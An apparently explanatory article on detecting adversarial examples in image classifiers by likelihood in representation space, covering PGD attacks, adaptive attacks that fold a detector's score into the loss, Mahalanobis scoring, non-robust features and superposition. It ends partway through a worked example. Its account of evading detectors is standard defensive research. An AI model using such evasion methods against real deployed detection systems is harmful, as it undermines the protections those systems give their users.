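# Detecting adversarial examples by likelihood in representation space: clusters, non-robust features and known weaknesses

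## What does a likelihood-based detector of adversarial examples do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, show a photograph of a bagel that a network classifies as a piano after an imperceptible change. They credit the discovery of adversarial examples to Battista Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

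A likelihood-based detector tries to notice that an input has been adversarially altered and refuses to classify it, whereas some other defences try to make the classifier give the right answer despite the alteration. The detector takes the vector that the network computes internally for an input and rejects the input if that vector is improbable under a statistical model of the vectors that ordinary inputs produce. Whether this works depends on where adversarial examples lie in the space of these vectors. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, found that they form clusters there. A related idea is that such clusters arise from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but whose link to it can be reversed by a small change to the input.

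### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a benign example (an ordinary, unaltered input) and $y$ its correct label. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ produces an adversarial example $x+\delta$ when

$$f(x)=y,\qquad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It stands in for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing. Without it an attacker could paste in a real piano, and "piano" would be the correct answer. The norm, written $\|\cdot\|_p$ or $\ell_p$, fixes how to measure the size of the change:

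- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$.
- $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of input values that change at all.

A perturbation can be within budget in one norm and far over budget in another. MNIST, one of the two datasets that recur in this literature, consists of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.3, the perturbation measures 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$, 8.4 in $\ell_2$, about 235 in $\ell_1$ and 784 in $\ell_0$. Joe and colleagues test MNIST detectors at budgets of 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.0 in $\ell_2$, 15 in $\ell_1$ and 25 in $\ell_0$, so this perturbation meets the first budget but far exceeds the other three. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of 60,000 colour photographs,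 each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane and truck. It is much harder than MNIST, and its usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is about 0.03.

Real attackers don't have to respect any of these norms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited for that reason, but defend it because its rules are clear and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

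### Projected gradient descent

To train a network, engineers compute the gradient of a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to the network's weights, and adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, and adjust the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

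$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and moves every input value up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ then brings the result back inside the budget. For $\ell_\infty$, it moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to exactly $\varepsilon$ away. When Joe and colleagues generate adversarial examples for training on MNIST, they use $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\alpha=0.01$ and 40 steps, which is more than enough steps for a pixel to move from its starting value to the edge of the budget. For testing, they run 1,000 steps.

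That rule describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is meant to make the network output one chosen label. It replaces $y$ in the loss with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to raise the probability the network assigns to that label.

PGD climbs a very irregular loss surface. To test whether it gets stuck on minor peaks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly concentrated with no outliers, even though the peaks were far apart. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better. This conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences. However, the conjecture concerns the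 classifier's loss. An attacker who must also evade a detector needs a different loss, and a good one can be hard to choose.

### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker needs access to the network. A white-box attacker has full access, including the weights. A black-box attacker may have only the classifier's output probabilities, its final label, or the training data. An attacker with only the training data can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target. This often succeeds, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks.

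An attacker who knows the classifier may not know about the detector, so *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) grades knowledge of the two separately. A detector that does well against "white-box attacks" may have been tested only against attackers who knew every weight of the classifier but didn't know about the detector. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of both, for instance by adding the detector's score to the loss that PGD maximises.

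Carlini and colleagues argue that only tests against adaptive attackers are very informative. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the computer security rule that a designer should assume the adversary knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, but should not rely on keeping the method secret. They consider resistance to attackers who are unaware of the detector a bare minimum. Joe and colleagues concede that complete access to the victim's system is unrealistic, but they assume it because it makes the test more thorough.

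### From representations to likelihoods

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations computed there. Detectors often use a layer near the output, where the network has turned thousands of pixel values into a vector from which a simple rule can predict the class. Inputs of the same class tend to have representations that are close together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) plots the final representations of CIFAR-10 test images from a 34-layer network, and they form ten clearly separate groups.

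A network's confidence in a class is relative, so it can be high even for an input that is unlikely under every class. Suppose two classes are equally common and an input's representation has a density of $10^{-20}$ under the first and $10^{-23}$ under the second. The first class then gets a probability of 99.9%, although inputs like this almost never occur in either class. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would therefore miss this one. A likelihood-based detector can catch it because it uses the densities themselves rather than their ratio.

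To fit a density is to choose a family of distributions and find the member that best matches the representations of the training data. Lee and colleagues choose one Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster for each class. Write $z_i$ for the representation of training input $x_i$, $N_c$ for the number of training inputs in class $c$ and $N$ for the total. The fit needs only the average of each class and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how widely the representations scatter in each direction:

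$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

Together the clusters form a Gaussian mixture. The likelihood of a new representation $z$ is the height of the fitted density at $z$. Each cluster's Gaussian shape is an assumption, and a detector depends on it most in the outer parts of the cluster, where there are few training points to check it against.

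Many papers speak of distances where others speak of likelihoods. For a Gaussian cluster the two give the same test, as the logarithm of its density shows:

$$\log p(z\mid c)=-\tfrac12\,\underbrace{(z-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)}_{d_c(z)^2}\;-\;\tfrac12\log\det\hat\Sigma\;-\;\tfrac m2\log 2\pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Only the first term depends on $z$. The quantity $d_c(z)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the cluster's centre in units of the cluster's own spread. As it grows the density falls, without exception, so "likelihood below a threshold" and "distance above a threshold" pick out exactly the same inputs. Take a flat cluster with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other. A point three units from the centre along the wide axis is at Mahalanobis distance 1. A point three units away along the narrow axis is at distance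 3, and its density is about 55 times lower. If the spread is 1 in every direction, as Joe and colleagues assume in their model, the Mahalanobis distance is just the Euclidean distance.

With several clusters, the distance to the nearest one is not exactly equivalent to the likelihood, because the mixture's density is a sum over all the clusters. Lee et al. and Joe et al. both score an input by this distance. When the clusters are far apart, this makes almost no difference, because the nearest cluster contributes nearly all of the sum.

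A detector of this kind then works as follows:

1. Pass the training data through the network, record the representations and fit the density.
2. Score a set of benign examples and choose a threshold that rejects a small, fixed share of them, often 1%.
3. For each new input, compute the representation and its likelihood. Reject the input if the likelihood is below the threshold, and otherwise return the classifier's label.

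Joe and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, because representations are more spread out in some classes than in others. The detector rejects unusual inputs without using any information about attacks, so it will reject an unusual photograph that nobody has altered and accept any adversarial example whose representation falls well inside a benign cluster.

### Measuring a detector

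The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags by mistake. Lee and colleagues count benign images as the positives, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of benign images. A threshold that flags more images raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the ROC AUC, summarizes it. *RAID* (2020), a paper on a different kind of detector, explains that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

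Neither measure quite captures what a defender wants to know, which is how often an attacker gets away with it. For that Joe and colleagues use the attack success ratio. If $q$ is a detector whose output is positive when it flags an input, the ratio is

$$S(f,q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon:\ f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ q(x+\delta)\le 0\big\}\Big],$$

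the share of test inputs for which some perturbation within the budget both causes an error and escapes detection. In their experiments they count only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector accepted before the attack. Nobody can search every perturbation, so a measured ratio is a lower bound: a better attack might succeed where PGD failed.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. A detector that rejects everything has an attack success ratio of zero and is useless. Joe and colleagues report the following figures for their own detector on MNIST, under an untargeted adaptive PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4:

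| False-positive rate | Attack success ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.09 |

In the same test, the ROC AUC averaged over the ten classes is 0.98, but the attacker still succeeds about half the time at the strictest threshold. The AUC is high because it averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the rates below 5%, where this detector misses the most adversarial examples, make up only a twentieth of that range. Most people would want to run a detector at those low rates. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone whose defence rejects inputs to publish the whole ROC curve.

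### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be far too high. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches every attack. Out of a million inputs, it will correctly flag 100 attacks. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 will be a real attack.

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the effect makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for intruders. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives in practice than its developers expected because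 of this effect.

How much the problem matters for adversarial examples depends on how common attacks are and on the consequences of wrongly rejecting an input, which image benchmarks leave out. A photo service that asks the user to try again can tolerate more false alarms than a system that calls in a human analyst each time. But false alarms still limit what a defender can gain by loosening the threshold. At the 5% setting that cut the attack success ratio to 0.09 in the MNIST test, the same traffic would produce about 500 false alarms for every attack. Getting down to one false alarm per attack would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so that rate corresponds to a single image, which is too few to measure it reliably.

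## What are non-robust features, and do adversarial examples contain them?

A network that labels a photograph "cat" is responding to patterns that went with that label in its training data. Some of these patterns, such as pointed ears, are easy to see. Others are too faint or scattered for a person to notice, but training only for accuracy does not stop a network from using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial perturbations often work by reversing the patterns that people can't see. Joe and colleagues built on this idea the same year, reasoning that if attacks exploit one kind of pattern, a detector might learn to recognise it.

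### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho .$$

In other words, $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Because of the scaling, $\rho$ can't exceed 1.

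A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Here an attacker picks the most damaging perturbation for each input, and the feature still points to the right class on average.

A **useful, non-robust** feature is ρ-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. It helps classify benign examples, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Joe and colleagues call this a vulnerable feature.

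An example with invented numbers shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each value is on average 0.01 above a baseline in pictures of frogs and 0.01 below it in pictures of trucks, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. The difference is too small to see in a single pixel, but the noise in the average of all 3,072 values is only about 0.0045, so the sign of the average gives the right class almost 99% of the time. After scaling, the feature's usefulness is 0.91. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 can lower every value in a frog picture by 0.03, which takes the average from +0.01 to −0.02. Usefulness under attack is −1.8. If the classes had differed from the baseline by 0.1 instead, the same attack would have left the average at +0.07, and the feature would have been robust.

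For any linear feature $f(x)=a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$ there is an exact formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most a perturbation of size 1 can change $a^\top x$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the frog example, the subtracted term is 2.7, three times the feature's usefulness.

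Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training uses perturbed images with their correct labels, which discourages the network from relying on features that an attack can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues treat a deep network's features as the activations in the layer just before the final classifier, which many detectors also model.

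### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a network on the perturbations and nothing else that would help it:

1. Train an ordinary network $C$ on the original training set.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the deterministic version, $t$ depends on $y$ by a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog gets the target "frog" and every frog the target "horse".
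3. Use a targeted attack to find an image close to $x$ that $C$ assigns to $t$: $\;x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L_C(x',t)$.
4. Label $x_{adv}$ as $t$. To a person it looks like a plain picture of a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these pairs in the ordinary way.
6. Test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
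|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine broad classes, so guessing would score about 11% there and 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, a picture's visible content has almost no connection with its label, so a network that relied on visible patterns should do little better than guessing. The deterministic version is a harsher test because every training picture that looks like a frog has the label "horse". A network that learned from visible patterns would therefore call a real frog a horse and score close to zero. Only the perturbation added to pictures of dogs connected the label "frog" to real frogs, yet the new network got 43.7% of the test images right.

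Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical of the result at first, but each reimplemented and reproduced it, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a set of invited comments in the journal Distill.

### Robustified data and transfer

The team also tried to remove only the non-robust features from the training images. They took an adversarially trained network with representation $g$. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and altered it by gradient descent to produce an image $x_r$ with a small distance $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$. They then gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. Any feature that the robust network doesn't use comes from the unrelated image and so has no link to the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these "robustified" images classified unaltered test images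 well and also resisted some attacks. When the team built the images from a non-robust network instead, accuracy stayed good but robustness almost vanished. They concluded that vulnerability depends partly on the data, since the training method was the same in both cases.

The robustness was modest, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) retested it with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several strong attacks. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, about half the usual one for CIFAR-10, a network trained on robustified images classified 12.37% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 0% for ordinary training.

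Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the features belong to the data, networks trained separately will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the deterministic dataset, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50 (a common image classifier with 50 layers). The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset.

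### Adversarial examples without useful features

The title of the 2019 paper suggests that adversarial examples are never mere bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some of them are. The method is to attack one network $f$ while keeping ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, on the correct answer, by minimising

$$L(f,x,t)+\tfrac1{10}\textstyle\sum_i L(f_i,x,y).$$

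The first term pulls $f$ towards the target class. The sum penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks, as a change to a shared feature would. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next class in the list as the target. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
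| Transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the examples: gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: gives the label that matches visible content in training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools its target almost every time, yet its perturbations hardly ever transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real images. The PGD column also supports the thesis less strongly than the original experiment did. With this budget, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, it followed the perturbations more often (33.2% against 27.3%). How strongly non-robust features influence a network therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the attack is set up.

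Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But once a network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability here.

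In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted all this. They replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not make the problem go away. They also pointed out that models could learn nothing from the examples that don't transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

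Nakkiran calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only elsewhere. Goh shows a related flaw: a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label can count as useful and non-robust, although it contains no predictive fragile pattern. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the deterministic experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only the irrelevant part. A new network trained on the attacked images would then associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set, which did not happen. This argument seems right, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

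### Could something else explain the result?

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly, though not reverse it. With random targets, robust features start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight shift towards the target creates a correlation that a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the real test set with random targets and 6.81%, below chance, with deterministic ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report a total of 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so leakage may account for a larger share than Goh's comparison implies. Ten linear features also give only a lower bound on leakage. The random-target figures therefore overstate what non-robust features can do alone.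 The deterministic-target figures are much more reliable on this point, and Engstrom and colleagues had designed that dataset partly to rule out leakage.

In the same discussion, Eric Wallace raised a different doubt, that the relabelled images might just let the new network copy the old one. He noted that a new network can also learn to classify real images from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its labels for unrelated kinds of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues replied that Wallace's explanation restates their own hypothesis, because copying helps on real images only if the copied features are useful there.

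### How separate are the two kinds of feature?

A non-robust feature could be an accident of the dataset, such as a faint texture that one camera leaves on most of the frog pictures, or a small piece of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found evidence for the meaningful kind. They trained a network on relabelled images with deterministic targets and tested it on robustified test images, which should carry only robust features of their class. If the network's non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, it should have scored no better than chance. It scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22–24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the visible patterns lowered this network's scores, so the true overlap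 is probably larger. With random targets the scores were 21–23% and 24–31%, but leakage could have raised those.

Springer and colleagues reasoned that if networks share robust features more than non-robust ones, attacks made on a slightly robust network should transfer better. As they predicted, targeted examples made on a network with a little adversarial training fooled other architectures far more often than those made on an ordinary network, which mostly failed.

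Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should count as features. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the representation-matching method, then trained networks on each version with labels and with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and compared its accuracy with that of the same training method on natural images. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust data reached 79.1% of the natural-image accuracy, and those trained on non-robust data reached 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

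Those numbers may reflect how prominent a feature is as much as how useful it is, which would make them less damning. In the non-robust images, the picture that a person can see comes from an unrelated image, and the pattern linked to the label is faint. A method that never uses labels is likely to encode the visible picture rather than the faint pattern. Either way, the transfer result limits the claim that any two models will learn the same non-robust features.

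### Superposition

A newer account puts the weakness in how a network stores its features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Any further features must overlap with others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the representation $h$ gives

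$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. For example, if 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.5.

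In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks used more superposition and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they had to use a proxy for superposition, the error of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. The error was lower for adversarially trained versions of the classifier, as one would expect if they contain less superposition. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they had no way to change it directly in a real network. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing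 that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. In small networks with more classes than dimensions, they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between features, and PGD found perturbations nearly parallel to it (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Transfer between separately trained copies rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced them into the same arrangement of features.

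The theory fit their image classifiers less closely. On CIFAR-10, overlap between the class directions predicted the pattern of an attack very well when the final representation had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions can't have been the main reason they worked. Overlap between finer features in earlier layers might have contributed, but that is harder to measure.

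In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis also worked, challenged some of the older evidence for superposition in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had often inferred superposition from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues that the cause in the early examples "wasn't superposition" but several ordinary and mostly fixable issues, as quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the figure for the older GPT-2 XL is about 70% of a sample of 500, whereas in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay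 defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Even if Cammarata is right, the superposition account of adversarial examples could still hold. Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether directions overlap, not by what individual neurons respond to. Rotating a set of perpendicular features out of alignment with the neurons makes every neuron respond to several of them, but the features still don't overlap. Conversely, a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet reads 1,000 classes from a 512-dimensional representation, as Stevinson and colleagues note. The 1,000 class directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each of the 512 units responds to only one feature.

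### Which of these claims does a detector depend on?

A detector that models the density of benign representations works only if adversarial representations are improbable under that density. The thesis of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, and in one respect makes it less likely. If a perturbed dog image carries real frog features, its representation moves towards those of real frogs, and a large enough move would put it among them. The detector is most likely to work if enough of the dog's features remain, because a dog's robust features should rarely occur with a frog's non-robust ones in benign images. The entanglement that Springer and colleagues found makes this less clear-cut, since some non-robust features respond to parts of the same patterns as the robust ones.

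Superposition gives more reason for optimism about detection. Stevinson and colleagues expect that attacks exploiting interference will activate combinations of features that natural images don't. Gorton and Lewis found something similar in the last stage of ResNet18, where PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. But images from the one-step FGSM attack activated only 1.02 times as many, and neither attack was designed to limit the number of active features.

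A detector that learns a cluster from examples of attacks also needs a regularity that carries over from the attacks it trained on to new ones. The deterministic relabelling experiment is good evidence that PGD examples have one. But a defender needs every successful perturbation within the budget to share it, and Nakkiran's attack shows that an attacker can avoid the useful features. A density model may still assign such examples low probability, since the attack was designed to move away from natural images. If so, the detector would detect them for a reason unrelated to non-robust features.

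Much of the remaining dispute matters little for detection. A detector works inside one network trained in one way, so fragile features don't need to be useful under other training methods or meaningful to people. Each neuron doesn't need to represent a single feature either. Rotating the representation doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, provided that the covariance matrix is rotated with it, so a detector that uses this distance gives the same results whether or not features line up with neurons.

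## Why might adversarial examples form a cluster, and do they?

Suppose an attack makes a network label a photograph of a dog as "frog". The attack should leave the dog's robust features mostly intact while adding a frog's non-robust ones, a combination rare in natural photographs. If the network's representation records both kinds of feature, the attacked photograph should fall in a region where benign examples are rare. Ilyas and colleagues describe their deterministically relabelled images in these terms, although they weren't trying to detect attacks.

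Adversarial representations could be rare among benign ones without lying close to each other. A detector that learns an adversarial cluster needs them to be close together, which the argument from mismatched features doesn't guarantee. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to pair a true class with a wrong one, so from that argument alone, we would expect up to 90 small groups. These would form one cluster only if the network computed something they have in common, such as the disagreement between the two kinds of feature.

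### A model with two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and inputs of class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It gives a high weight to any direction in which the class means differ and each class varies little. A step in such a direction that is small in the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the attacker, is large in Mahalanobis distance, which measures length relative to the spread of the data.

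Their Theorem 1 measures the damage that this mismatch allows. Let $v=x-y\mu$ be an input's deviation from the centre of its class, and let the loss be its squared Mahalanobis distance from that centre. The attacker raises the loss but pays a penalty $C$ for each unit of squared perturbation length:

$$\max_\delta\;(v+\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta)-C\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

(The theorem as printed has the length unsquared, but its result requires the square.) Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta)=C\delta$, so $\delta=(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}v$. The attack therefore turns the deviation $v$ into $(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1})v$. Averaging over $v$, whose covariance is $\Sigma$, gives the expected increase in loss:

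$$\mathcal L_{adv}-\mathcal L=\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The penalty $C$ has to exceed one divided by the smallest variance. Otherwise the attacker could gain without limit by moving along the narrowest direction. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the Mahalanobis distance is then just a rescaled version of the attacker's norm.

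The formula is a sum with one term for each direction. If the variance along direction $i$ is $s_i$, its term is $\big(\tfrac{Cs_i}{Cs_i-1}\big)^2-1$. With $C=125$, a direction with variance 1 adds 0.016 to the loss, and a direction with variance 0.01 adds 24. If both directions had a variance of 0.505, which keeps the total variance the same, together they would add only 0.065.

The loss in this theorem is the distance from the true class. A detector has no access to the true class, so it measures the distance to the predicted one. An attack could make an input very improbable for its true class but typical of another, so the theorem explains why attacks work but not whether a detector can catch them.

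### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Let $x_1$ be a robust feature with mean $2y$ and standard deviation 1, and let $x_2$ be a non-robust feature with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The two vary independently within each class. Either feature alone would give the right class 97.7% of the time. The optimal classifier combines them into the score

$$2x_1+20x_2$$

and answers $+1$ if the score is positive.

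An input at the centre of class $+1$, $(2,\,0.2)$, has a score of 8. If an attacker lowers $x_2$ by 0.5, the input moves to $(2,\,-0.3)$, the score falls to $4-6=-2$, and the classifier outputs $-1$. Lowering $x_1$ by the same amount would reduce the score by only 1.

Now suppose that a detector sees both features. The centre of the predicted class is $(-2,\,-0.2)$, and the squared Mahalanobis distance to it is

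$$\frac{(2+2)^2}{1^2}+\frac{(-0.3+0.2)^2}{0.1^2}=16+1=17 .$$

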